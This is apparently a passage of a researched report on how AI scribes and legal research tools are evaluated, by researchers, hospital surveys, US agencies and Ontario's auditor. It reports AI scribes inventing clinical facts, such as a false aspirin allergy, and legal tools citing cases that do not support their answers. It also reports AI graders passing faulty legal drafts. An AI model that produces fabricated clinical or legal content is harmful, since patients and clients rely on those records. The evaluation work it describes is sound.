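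Stinard had an interest in the result. He built the better-scoring system, prepared the original references and founded a company that is exploring uses for the technology. This calls for caution about the system's advantage, but less about the defects he reported in the references, since the outside physicians found more than he did.

### The same notes under different standards

Graders can see the same fault and still disagree over whether it should count. A recent study of AI scribes, tools that draft medical notes from a recorded consultation, measured how much this matters. (Ontario was buying such software when it gave accuracy 4% of the score.)

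In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Many of the consultations involved real clinicians, with actors as patients. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, searched each note for errors in twelve separate passes. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review.

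Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then compared each alleged error with the full note and transcript, under instructions to reject the allegation if there was any defensible reason to. A third model settled disagreements. The models upheld 618 allegations, which correspond to about 265 distinct errors because several passes often found the same one. Of the notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one upheld error.

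Some of the errors were serious. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's reply to a question about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two scribes reported physical examinations during telephone calls. The test itself partly caused other errors, because the researchers gave the scribes no patient records and the scribes filled the gaps with invented names and dates. Excluding invented names and dates, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%.

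#### Changing only the instruction

Fox and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 alleged errors. The new instruction was to uphold an allegation if a reasonable reviewer would want the text corrected before it entered the patient's record, even if the fault was minor or arguable. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Alleged errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
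|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling splits | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Uphold if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction alone raised the share of allegations Claude Opus 5 upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Every allegation it upheld under the first instruction was also upheld under the second, so it applied the same ordering with a much lower threshold. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.5 had a smaller effect, but still doubled the share of faulty notes.

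About 72% of the notes are acceptable under the first instruction and 3% under the second. A hospital that wants to know how much correcting its doctors will have to do should use something like the second. If it is worried mainly about dangerous mistakes, the second instruction will make them hard to find among trivial ones. A pass mark such as "no more than 30% of notes with an error" means little until the hospital has chosen an instruction and written it down.

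The share of allegations that the reviewers upheld varied widely by type of fault. Under the first instruction, they upheld only 4.3% of the allegations in the sample that text was in the wrong part of the note, so this fault accounted for few upheld errors. Under the second instruction, they upheld 88.5%. Across the whole study, the reviewers upheld 6.1% of alleged omissions under the first instruction, compared with 24.6% of allegations of invented content.

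An AI model re-examined 40 rejected omissions and found that in ten of them the supposedly missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Whether these count as omissions is a matter of judgement, because a doctor who looks only at the medication list will miss an allergy recorded three paragraphs earlier. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in this study but 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers, and differences in how such cases were judged may explain part of the gap.

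The standard also affected the comparison between products. Under the first instruction, reviewers upheld allegations against the worst scribe about 4.5 times as often as against the best. Under the second, the ratio was 1.2, and the other two scribes swapped ranks. The best scribe stayed first. The researchers warn against ranking the products at all, partly because one scribe received transcripts while the others received audio.

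#### What the clinicians' checks add

A physician on the research team checked 21 of the upheld errors without knowing the AI reviewers' verdicts and agreed with 20. An independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. These checks suggest that most of the 618 errors are real.

Each clinician also judged some allegations that the AI reviewers had rated important but rejected, and they considered all 13 of these genuine too. If that is typical, many of the notes the study counted as free of errors contained errors, and 31.3% is too low even for important faults.

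Together, the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 allegations they saw. They may have been right, or they may have tended to accept any alleged error. Including allegations known to be false would have helped to show which.

The authors work for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. They used none of the company's products in the measurements and have published their instructions and results, but not the full text of the notes. They have an interest in persuading buyers that evaluation is difficult and worth paying for. That interest is less likely to have biased the instruction experiment than the headline rate, because the experiment shows the rate both rising and falling.

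Vendors have found the same dependence in their own products. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues, all of whom had ties to the vendor whose scribe they tested. An automated reviewer reported errors in 24.4% of the AI-written notes, while clinicians working unaided reported them in 6.2%. These percentages don't show which was more accurate. If the automated reviewer was right about every note, the clinicians missed about three quarters or more of the faulty ones, but if the clinicians were right, about three quarters of the notes it flagged were false alarms.

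Asking more clinicians might not settle whether a reported error is genuine, either. In another study by Bergman's group, ten clinicians judged reported errors in notes and agreed only a little more than chance would predict (0.24 on a scale similar to kappa). Researchers at a different vendor reduced the share of notes with a reported error from 35.2% to 9.1% by accepting reasonable clinical inferences that the transcript did not state.

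A hospital comparing AI scribes could therefore see a fourfold difference between two vendors' error rates even when the products are equally good. NHS England tells organisations adopting a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but that rate is hard to interpret without the instructions the reviewers followed. The hospital would be safer running the same consultations through each product and grading the notes under one written standard. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on the models' part in the search and review of all 565 notes. A test of 115 notes would be too small to distinguish two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

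In the closest example of a user organisation doing its own grading, physicians in a pilot checked notes from their own clinics. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) reports that 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months and graded 356 of them. They recorded accidental omissions, accidental inclusions, hallucinations and bias, and rated how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected. Accidental omission was the most common problem, occurring in 18% of the graded notes.

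These graders had medical training and first-hand knowledge of the visit, so the pilot is a poor guide to how well a purchasing team would do, particularly at spotting omissions. Without a recording or transcript, someone who was not in the room cannot know that the patient mentioned an allergy the note leaves out.

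## Re-audits of legal AI evaluations

Finding the sources cited in a legal answer does not establish that the answer is correct, although legal answers usually name their cases or statutes and so seem easier to check than notes of unrecorded consultations. The study of Colombian law showed that a citation can name a real law that does not support the claim. A later court may also have overruled a cited case, or the case may apply only in another jurisdiction.

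### What a citation check can miss

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer from Lexis+ AI about police searches in California. The tool wrote that if a driver cannot produce identification, officers may search the places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet. It added that the court had upheld such a search in *Arturo D.*, and it cited *People v. Lopez*.

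This answer presents the rule from *Arturo D.* as current law and cites *Lopez*, the case that overturned it. A clerk with no legal training could still pass the answer after checking that the link opens a real California case that concerns a car search and discusses *Arturo D.* A lawyer would also check what the court decided in *Lopez*, and so would find the error.

A citator, which shows whether later courts have rejected a case, would catch this error if the clerk looked up *Arturo D.* as well as the cited case. Another Lexis+ AI answer, about abortion law, cited a case that was still valid and had a favourable symbol in the company's citator. But the answer relied on a passage in that case about *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

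Searching a judgment for the words of an AI tool's answer can also mislead. One answer from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game Second Life. Nearly the same words appear in the judgment, but the court was describing an announcement by the defendant. Another answer was that Nebraska's Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which a lawyer would recognise as wrong without looking anything up because no state court can do that.

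### The Stanford study of legal research tools

A Stanford-led study examined what legal AI vendors were telling buyers. LexisNexis, which makes Lexis+ AI, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content, and one of its executives said this method reduced them "to nearly zero". The companies' tools search a legal database, then have a language model write an answer from the documents they find.

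Magesh and colleagues compiled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not choose questions after seeing which ones a product got wrong. They later reworded a few, with little effect on the results. Eighty questions were about general legal research, including some from practice bar exams. The answers to another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, and 30 questions asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. For example, one asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

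The graders first decided whether each answer was correct. Any false statement made an answer incorrect, even if the statement was irrelevant to the question, but a true answer that left something out counted as correct. For correct answers, the graders then checked whether the sources supported the main claims. The researchers called an answer "hallucinated" if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. This is broader than the word's usual meaning, which is invented content. They called an answer "incomplete" if it did not address the question or lacked citations for its main claims.

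The table gives the results for the products as they were between March and May 2024. The last column leaves out incomplete answers.

| Product | Correct and supported | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
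| GPT-4, without a legal database | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each gave 34 hallucinated answers, a rate of 17%, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. It searches only practical guides written by the company's lawyers, so it often had no material to answer from. A buyer who compared only the hallucination rates would miss this difference in completeness.

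Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include a false statement. About 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers involved a reasoning error, such as stating the opposite of what a court had decided. For Lexis+ AI, the most common cause was a poor search (47%). A clerk may find reasoning errors harder to catch, because the cited case can be on the right subject.

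A clerk could have graded the same answers by checking only that each one addressed the question and had a citation with a working link. If all the links worked, the clerk would have passed every complete answer, whether right or wrong. Lexis+ AI would have scored 82% instead of 65%, and Westlaw's tool 75% instead of 42%, reducing the gap between them from 23 points to 7.

#### Who graded the answers and how far they agreed

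The researchers say they relied on their "expert domain knowledge in law" but do not describe the graders as practising lawyers. According to *AI on Trial* (2024), Stanford HAI's summary of the work, the team included a law professor and two students taking law degrees alongside doctorates.

Three people did the original grading. A fourth, who had the written instructions but not the others' marks, regraded a sample of 48 answers and gave the same verdict on 85% of them (kappa 0.77). That is good agreement for legal work. Thomson Reuters' advice on testing legal AI (2025) reports that attorneys can disagree on about 25% of answers to more complex questions.

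Seven disagreements in 48 answers make any single verdict somewhat uncertain, but they would hardly change a product's overall rate if they fell evenly in both directions.

### The vendors' objections

The study's first version, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' three requests for access, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports the company's reply that this product was not meant for researching cases and statutes. The objection was fair, and it affected how buyers could interpret the comparison. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* advertised that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of its rival's product.

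It is less clear why Thomson Reuters refused. 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools* points out that the company had not released the Westlaw tool to any academic institution, so it had not singled out Stanford.

Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, and they put their questions to it. The tool gave about twice as many complete answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but also about twice as many hallucinated answers. The researchers rechecked every answer they had marked as hallucinated, which barely changed the results.

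LexisNexis told LawSites that its own analysis showed a much lower rate, that the researchers had defined hallucination broadly, and that it had released an improved version in late April 2024. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not cover that version. The company's promise of a "hallucination-free linked citation" may mean only that the link leads to a real document, a standard the *Lopez* answer would meet.

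#### A 90% score and a 42% score

Thomson Reuters also disputed the updated results. It said its own tests had found Westlaw's tool about 90% accurate, and that the study included types of question the company rarely or never saw from customers. In the company's tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a senior lawyer resolved disagreements, so a lack of legal expertise is unlikely to explain the gap.

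The published counts allow a partial check of the objection that the test questions were unrepresentative. Questions with false premises and questions about simple facts are probably the least typical of a lawyer's research, but removing both groups raises the Westlaw tool's hallucination rate from 33% to 37%. The remaining questions may still be harder than a typical customer's, because the researchers deliberately chose challenging ones. They say that their rates do not estimate how often the tools err in everyday use.

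The two sides also scored answers differently. Thomson Reuters told Artificial Lawyer in an interview (*Thomson Reuters*, 2024) that it considered how helpful an answer was overall and how much harm an inaccuracy could do, so a grader could notice an error and still pass the answer. To give Westlaw's tool 90% on the Stanford questions, a grader would have had to pass all the incomplete answers and about 70% of the hallucinated ones. Easier questions may explain much of the gap, but outsiders cannot tell how much because Thomson Reuters did not release the questions or the marks behind its figure.

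The Stanford rule treats an answer with one wrong date the same as an answer that is wrong throughout, which is a good argument for weighing errors by harm. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, argues that a wrong citation in an otherwise correct answer does little harm, because a researcher who reads the source will notice the error. Dahn runs product management for Westlaw, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is reasonable if the user is a lawyer who reads the sources.

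Expecting users to check the cited sources is less reasonable if the user is a resident, or a clerk deciding whether to buy the product. Thomson Reuters later warned that the cited sources sometimes support a wrong answer, so users also need to check the answer with a citator or similar tools. It recommends measuring how often users reach the right answer after all these checks, and how long they take. That test would suit a law firm, but it still requires someone who knows whether the final answer is right.

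A firm that disagrees with the Stanford grading rule can apply its own. The researchers have published about half of their questions, with the tools' answers and the grades they gave them, and are keeping the rest for future tests. A lawyer could regrade the published answers and count only errors that might change the advice to a client.

The rates are too old to guide a purchase today. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for that reason.

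### The Vals reports

Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, published two comparisons of legal products in 2025. Law firms supplied questions and documents for the February report. LegalTechTalk reported beforehand that the firms would also write reference answers, and that Vals's software would grade the responses with their sources hidden. Under this plan, the evaluation would draw on lawyers' knowledge mainly through the reference answers.

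The report compared the products with a group of lawyers. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the lawyers did better at editing contracts and at finding information in US company filings, where they scored 70.1% against 55.2% for the only AI product that took part. At least one product beat the lawyers at summarising documents and answering questions about them. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that Lexis+ AI withdrew from every task except legal research. LexisNexis said the timing had not worked.

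The October report covered legal research, with 200 questions on US law. This time a group of law firms and academics evaluated the answers blind, using a detailed rubric (Legal Tech Monitor, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). The criteria were accuracy, authoritativeness and appropriateness (Scott, *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*, 2025). Separating accuracy from authoritativeness is useful because an answer can state the law correctly but cite a poor source.

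The published results compare three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with practising lawyers. The AI tools were more accurate overall, but the lawyers did better on questions that needed more nuanced judgement. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing. None of the three commercial legal tools in the Stanford study was included, so these results cannot show whether those tools' error rates have fallen.

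At least one major vendor took part and then chose to keep its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vendors may have good reasons to withdraw, but those with poor scores have more incentive to do so. If they can decide after seeing their results, the published scores will tend to make the market look better than it is. A buyer considering a product missing from the results learns nothing about its accuracy from the other products' scores.

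### When legal experts check an AI grader

The Polish exam mentioned earlier was close to a legal acceptance test. Poland's Public Procurement Office ran it to learn how far language models could support the officials who rule on procurement disputes. The jury and GPT-4o both graded the three models' drafts, and GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark for the written part was 50 out of 100. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* reports both sets of marks.

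| Model | Written judgment, jury's mark | Written judgment, AI grader's mark | Multiple-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 74% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 40% (ran out of time) |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 70% |

The jury failed all three drafts, and the AI grader passed all three by at least 35 points. For the use of legal provisions, the jury gave every draft zero, while the AI grader gave each one 28 out of 30. The AI grader also put the drafts within five points of one another, so the office could not have told from its marks that Bielik's was far worse than the others. The two graders were much closer on style and language, where the AI grader gave each draft 8 out of 10 and the jury gave 7, 7 and 3.

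Three drafts about one case are too few to estimate a false-pass rate, and GPT-4o is an old model. The jury probably knew it was marking AI work and may have been harsher as a result, but citing a non-existent statute would be hard to accept from anyone.

The multiple-choice results show that a faulty system could pass even with perfect grading. A clerk with an answer key can mark such a test without knowing procurement law. Bielik answered 70% of those questions correctly, but the judgment it wrote scored 8 points out of 100. An office that used only the multiple-choice test would have missed the serious errors in that judgment.

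An AI grader can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers rechecked an AI grader's verdicts on answers to questions about statutes. By their judgement, it passed only about 3% of the wrong answers but failed 15% of the right ones. It therefore scored the system at 62% when 72% of the answers were right.

Those two raters had no specialist legal training. They had the official answer and the relevant legal documents for each question, and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88). This is encouraging for a buyer that has such material, but an official answer helps only with the points it covers. Thomson Reuters warns that AI answers often add exceptions or cases that the reference answer does not mention, and that graders who look only at it will miss errors in those additions.

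Agreement between AI graders and experts also varies by area of law. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer (2026) compared the two on German law exam solutions. Given a sample solution and a rubric, the AI graders reached an agreement of 0.91 in public law but only 0.60 in criminal law, where 1 is perfect agreement. A law office that checked its AI grader on planning disputes would need to check it again before using it on criminal cases.

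### Lawyers who did not check

Legal training does not help lawyers catch errors if they don't read the sources. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer faced sanctions after filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. Dahn says that the lawyer had not read any of the cases he cited. Stanford HAI notes that many similar incidents have followed. These incidents show that qualified people sometimes pass on an AI system's errors without checking its output, even in work they sign and submit to a judge.

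A list of such incidents cannot show how often AI use leads to invented cases, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and contained none. Stanford HAI reported research in November 2026 that found signs of AI use in more than a third of civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed that year in two California counties. The list could therefore grow because more people use AI, even if each of them makes fewer mistakes.

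The list also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. An invented case is easy to expose, because an opposing lawyer who searches for it will not find it. A real case cited for something it does not support may look like an ordinary weak argument or go unnoticed. A count of court decisions on invented citations will therefore miss most errors like the one in the *Lopez* answer. It also does not give a false-pass rate for lawyers, because a lawyer who never opened the cases was not grading them.

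No published study appears to have had lawyers regrade the answers from an acceptance test run by a law office or public agency. The best-known account of a buyer's test concerns Paul Weiss, a large US law firm that spent nearly a year and a half testing a legal AI product. According to Stanford HAI, the firm did not develop "hard metrics" because checking the output took so much work that any savings were difficult to measure. A second grader would therefore have had no recorded marks to compare with their own.

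## Surveys of who tests purchased AI systems

Many buyers can't spend well over a year testing an AI system, as Paul Weiss did, and some don't test at all. The best figures on how many buyers test come from US hospitals, which answer a yearly questionnaire from their trade association about the software they use.

### Hospitals and their predictive models

The 2023 questionnaire drew answers from 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota, and Nong and colleagues analysed the answers in *Health Affairs* in 2025. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of deteriorating or of missing an appointment. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy,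 bias*.

The 61% appears to count only hospitals that had evaluated "all" or "most" of their models for accuracy. Hospitals could also answer "some", "few" or "none", and about 80% had checked at least one model.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analyses hospitals' answers to the 2024 questionnaire. Among hospitals with predictive models, 66% had evaluated most or all of them for accuracy and 53% for bias. A third of these hospitals did not check most of their models in any of the three ways the questionnaire covered (accuracy, bias and monitoring after deployment).

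In 2024, about 15% of hospitals with predictive models built into their patient record systems answered "don't know" when asked about accuracy. The survey was meant to be completed by the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT.

The table shows how the 2024 answers differed among hospitals with built-in models. Each percentage is the share of these hospitals that had evaluated most or all of their built-in models.

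| Type of hospital | For accuracy | For bias |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| 400 or more beds | 74% | 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% |
| All others | 74% | 60% |

Belonging to a health system made far more difference than a hospital's size. Part of the gap between system and independent hospitals may come from the wording of the question, which covers evaluations using data from "your hospital or health system". If a system's head office tests a model once, every hospital in the system can answer yes, even those whose patients were not in the data, while an independent hospital has to run its own test to answer yes.

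In the 2023 data, hospitals with higher profit margins tested more often, and so did hospitals that built their own models. Nong and colleagues think this is because building and evaluating a model take similar technical expertise. This is worrying for acceptance testing, since the hospitals that rely most on vendors' claims are the least likely to check them. Hospitals that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up were also less likely to report testing than those that used them to predict risks for inpatients.

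### Why these figures say little about chatbots and scribes

A hospital can often test a predictive model without a grader. If the model predicts which patients will be readmitted within a month, a data analyst with no medical training can wait a month and check its predictions against the readmissions in the records. Some outcomes, such as whether a patient had sepsis, are less clear-cut because they depend on a doctor's judgement. A discharge summary written by a language model has no later outcome to check it against, so somebody has to read it and decide whether it is right.

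Everson and colleagues think some of the skills carry over from predictive to generative AI, and some surely do, such as drawing a fair sample. Knowing whether a summary has left out a drug interaction is a different skill. A hospital that answered "all models" in 2024 may have had no experience of grading text.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the answers of 2,203 hospitals to the 2025 survey and found that 77% used generative AI. Use of generative AI tools built into the record system rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. AI scribes were the most common use (73%), and 32% of hospitals had a chatbot for patients. Most hospitals using generative AI got at least some of it from an outside company: 85% used tools from a third party and 61% used tools from the company that supplied their record system,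 while 29% had developed some themselves.

Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals were still less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI in 2025, after adjusting for other hospital characteristics, but found no significant difference for generative AI. Critical access hospitals, which as a group tested their predictive models less often than others, are therefore buying generative tools, which are harder to test.

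The 2024 data already showed some of this. Among hospitals with predictive models, 28% of those that did none of the three checks for most of their models were using generative AI. Based on the published shares, they made up about 23% of the generative AI users among hospitals with predictive models. Of the hospitals that did all three checks, 40% were using generative AI and another 40% planned to adopt it within a year. These hospitals may have been more cautious, or they may have been waiting for their vendor to offer it.

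#### What the questionnaire counts as accuracy

The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) includes separate questions about evaluating generative AI. Richwine and colleagues' paper covers adoption but does not report the answers to these questions. When the answers appear, readers will need to interpret them carefully because of how the questionnaire describes accuracy.

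The survey's example of accuracy for predictive models is "sensitivity or specificity", meaning the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags, or the share without it whom the model does not flag. For generative AI, the example is "usefulness of generated text". A doctor can find a draft note useful because it saves ten minutes of typing, even if it records an allergy the patient doesn't have. A hospital that surveyed its doctors' satisfaction with an AI scribe could therefore fairly answer that it had evaluated the scribe's accuracy, even if nobody had compared the notes with recordings.

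#### Who is accountable

The questionnaire also has a question about who is accountable for evaluating AI. In 2024, when it covered only predictive models, 66% of hospitals named a committee or task force for such models, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. Three quarters named more than one option, and 3% named none.

These answers don't show who did the grading. A committee can be accountable for a test that a junior analyst carried out, and a head of cardiology can sign off results without reading any of the output. The options also mix clinical and technical expertise. For example, "designated senior executive" covers the chief medical information officer, who is usually a doctor, as well as the chief information officer and the director of technology, who usually aren't.

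### US government agencies

The GAO's April 2026 review covers far fewer purchases in more depth. GAO auditors examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government. They read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved and others at the Department of Commerce. They chose the 13 for variety, so the review can't show how common any problem is.

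Officials at all five agencies had difficulty working out how to test AI before and after awarding a contract. They lacked technical experts, who could have helped with tasks such as judging vendors' proposals and setting performance measures. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, which was buying software to help assess veterans' benefits claims, officials struggled to set effective criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise.

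Nobody complained of a shortage of domain expertise, perhaps because the department employs many people who know the rules on veterans' benefits. But the GAO does not report who assessed the outputs in any of the 13 acquisitions, so it is unclear whether the agencies used their subject specialists.

Federal guidance does not guarantee that agency teams include experts in the subject an AI system deals with. The White House budget office tells agencies to assemble teams with expertise in 11 named fields, including cybersecurity, privacy, budgeting and law, but covers subject knowledge only under "other areas as necessary". Officials on Maven, a military system that picks out possible targets in satellite and aerial images, listed computer scientists, software engineers, testers, cybersecurity experts and product managers on their teams. They did not list image analysts, though they may have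 consulted them as users.

#### Tests that were missing or left no record

Several of the 13 cases show how a purchase can go ahead with little testing. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. To meet a deadline, it used an existing contract, whose terms did not let it require the vendor to test the system after the award. The GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that the agency had not specified. Without a requirement, a buyer has no agreed standard for judging whether a chatbot's answers are good enough.

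In another FEMA purchase, people did notice errors. The agency used a model to assess damage to buildings from aerial images, and officials found that it struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, and FEMA kept the vendor on for another 12 months. That may have been reasonable if the model was still good at finding damaged buildings. But other FEMA staff using the same contract had no record to warn them. (FEMA had retired both systems by February 2026.)

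Other agencies tested AI systems before deciding whether to adopt them fully. Maven's officials used small contracts to try several vendors' products before committing to larger ones. GSA officials were running reliability tests on several AI models before signing multi-year contracts for a government-wide chatbot service. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool for spotting signs of suicidal thoughts in survey responses before it went into full use, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. Officials there did not record what they had learned, although the department had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention.

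#### The Pentagon and the tax agency

Between June and August 2025, a second GAO review asked ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI use each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, seven respondents said the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not.

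These answers are more about what happens around a test than about the test itself. Monitoring could catch errors that an acceptance test missed, but only if the people doing it can recognise them. The ten cases are also a small fraction of the 378 AI uses the department had counted by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was probably higher.

The evidence on the US tax agency is even thinner. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the agency has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them. A risk assessment identifies what could go wrong and how badly. It can help an agency decide which systems need the most careful testing, but the agency could complete one without checking any of the systems' answers.

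### What "we evaluated it" leaves out

Suppose two hospitals buy the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time. One has a clerk grade its answers. Like the city's clerk in the earlier example, this clerk passes 60% of wrong answers and fails 2% of right ones. The other hospital uses a specialist, who passes 5% of wrong answers and fails 2% of right ones. The first hospital measures an accuracy of 90.4% and the second 79.4%, but both would truthfully answer in a survey that they had evaluated the chatbot for accuracy.

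Asking the hospitals for their scores would make the comparison worse, because the hospital with the weaker grader would report the higher score. If both required a score of 85%, only the specialist's hospital would reject the chatbot. The survey covers only the tools a hospital has, so it would leave out that hospital's test and record only the one that missed the problem.

The wording also lets a hospital answer yes if the vendor ran the evaluation on the hospital's data, if the evaluation took place a year after the hospital signed the contract, or if the results were poor and the hospital kept the product anyway. Only about half of hospitals respond (51.5% in 2024). The researchers adjust for differences in size, ownership and location, but they can't adjust for the fact that hospitals with evaluations to report may be more likely to reply.

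Hospital surveys would be much more useful if they included questions on how many outputs the hospital checked, who graded them, what the graders compared them with, and how many they judged wrong. The American Hospital Association (2026) added AI agents to its latest questionnaire but kept the same questions about evaluation and accountability, so the next results will have the same gaps. Even the extra questions would not reveal how many errors the graders missed. An auditor with access to a buyer's files, as in Ontario, is better able to find out who the graders were than researchers running a survey.

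## Government audits of purchased AI systems

In Ontario, the buyer's files showed that medical professionals graded notes from competing AI scribes and recorded errors in those of all 20 vendors later approved. The buyer had the expertise it needed, but accuracy counted for so little in the total score that the graders' findings had little effect on the result.

The Auditor General of Ontario, who audits the provincial government and reports to its legislature, published these findings in May 2026.

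### Two consultations for every scribe

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, designed the purchase in consultation with the Ministry of Health and two health organisations, OntarioMD and Ontario Health. It drew up a list of approved vendors from which doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists could buy an AI scribe at a discount. They could also use a product that was not on the list.

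Bidders first had to declare that their products met certain requirements, such as producing comprehensive notes. Evaluators then scored the bids on 51 requirements, only one of which tested accuracy. For that test, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their scribes and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

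| Fault recorded by the evaluators | Approved vendors with the fault, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missing mental health details in at least one test | 17 |
| Missing mental health details in both tests | 6 |

The invented content included referrals for therapy and orders for blood tests that nobody in the recordings had mentioned. Some notes included the phrase "no masses found", although nobody had discussed masses. A doctor reading that line later could mistake it for an examination result.

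Some accounts of the audit, including the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), report that 30% of vendors had omissions. *Scaling Up* summarises a meeting at which the Auditor General, Shelley Spence, presented her findings. The 30% figure counts only the six vendors whose notes had gaps in both tests; 85% had a gap in at least one. If each vendor submitted one note per recording, 23 of the 40 notes lacked mental health details, making omission the most common fault in the table. The evaluators could identify omissions because they knew what the patient and doctor had said.

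Two consultations are too few to judge an AI scribe, because a scribe that makes a serious error in one in five notes has a 64% chance of producing two notes without any serious errors.

The vendors also generated the notes unobserved, on their own premises, and signed a statement that they had not edited them. A vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note. If a scribe gets the drug wrong half the time, five runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one note with the right drug. The auditors warned of this risk but did not report that any vendor had done it. The number of faults suggests that most vendors either submitted an ordinary note or chose poorly among several.

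### How the scribes passed

Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points. A bid needed 371 points, or 70%, and no single criterion had a minimum.

| Criterion | Points available | Average for the 20 approved vendors | Share of points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 86% |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 89 | 68% |
| System security | 93 | 55 | 59% |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 | 89% |
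| Clinical format, such as templates and languages | 47 | 43 | 91% |
| Business, including price and training | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Total | 530 | 405 | 76% |

A vendor whose scribe got no points for the accuracy of its notes needed 371 of the other 510 points (73%) to be approved, only 20 more than a vendor with full marks for accuracy (351, or 69%). The average approved vendor got 12 points for accuracy and would still have had 393 points without them, 22 more than it needed.

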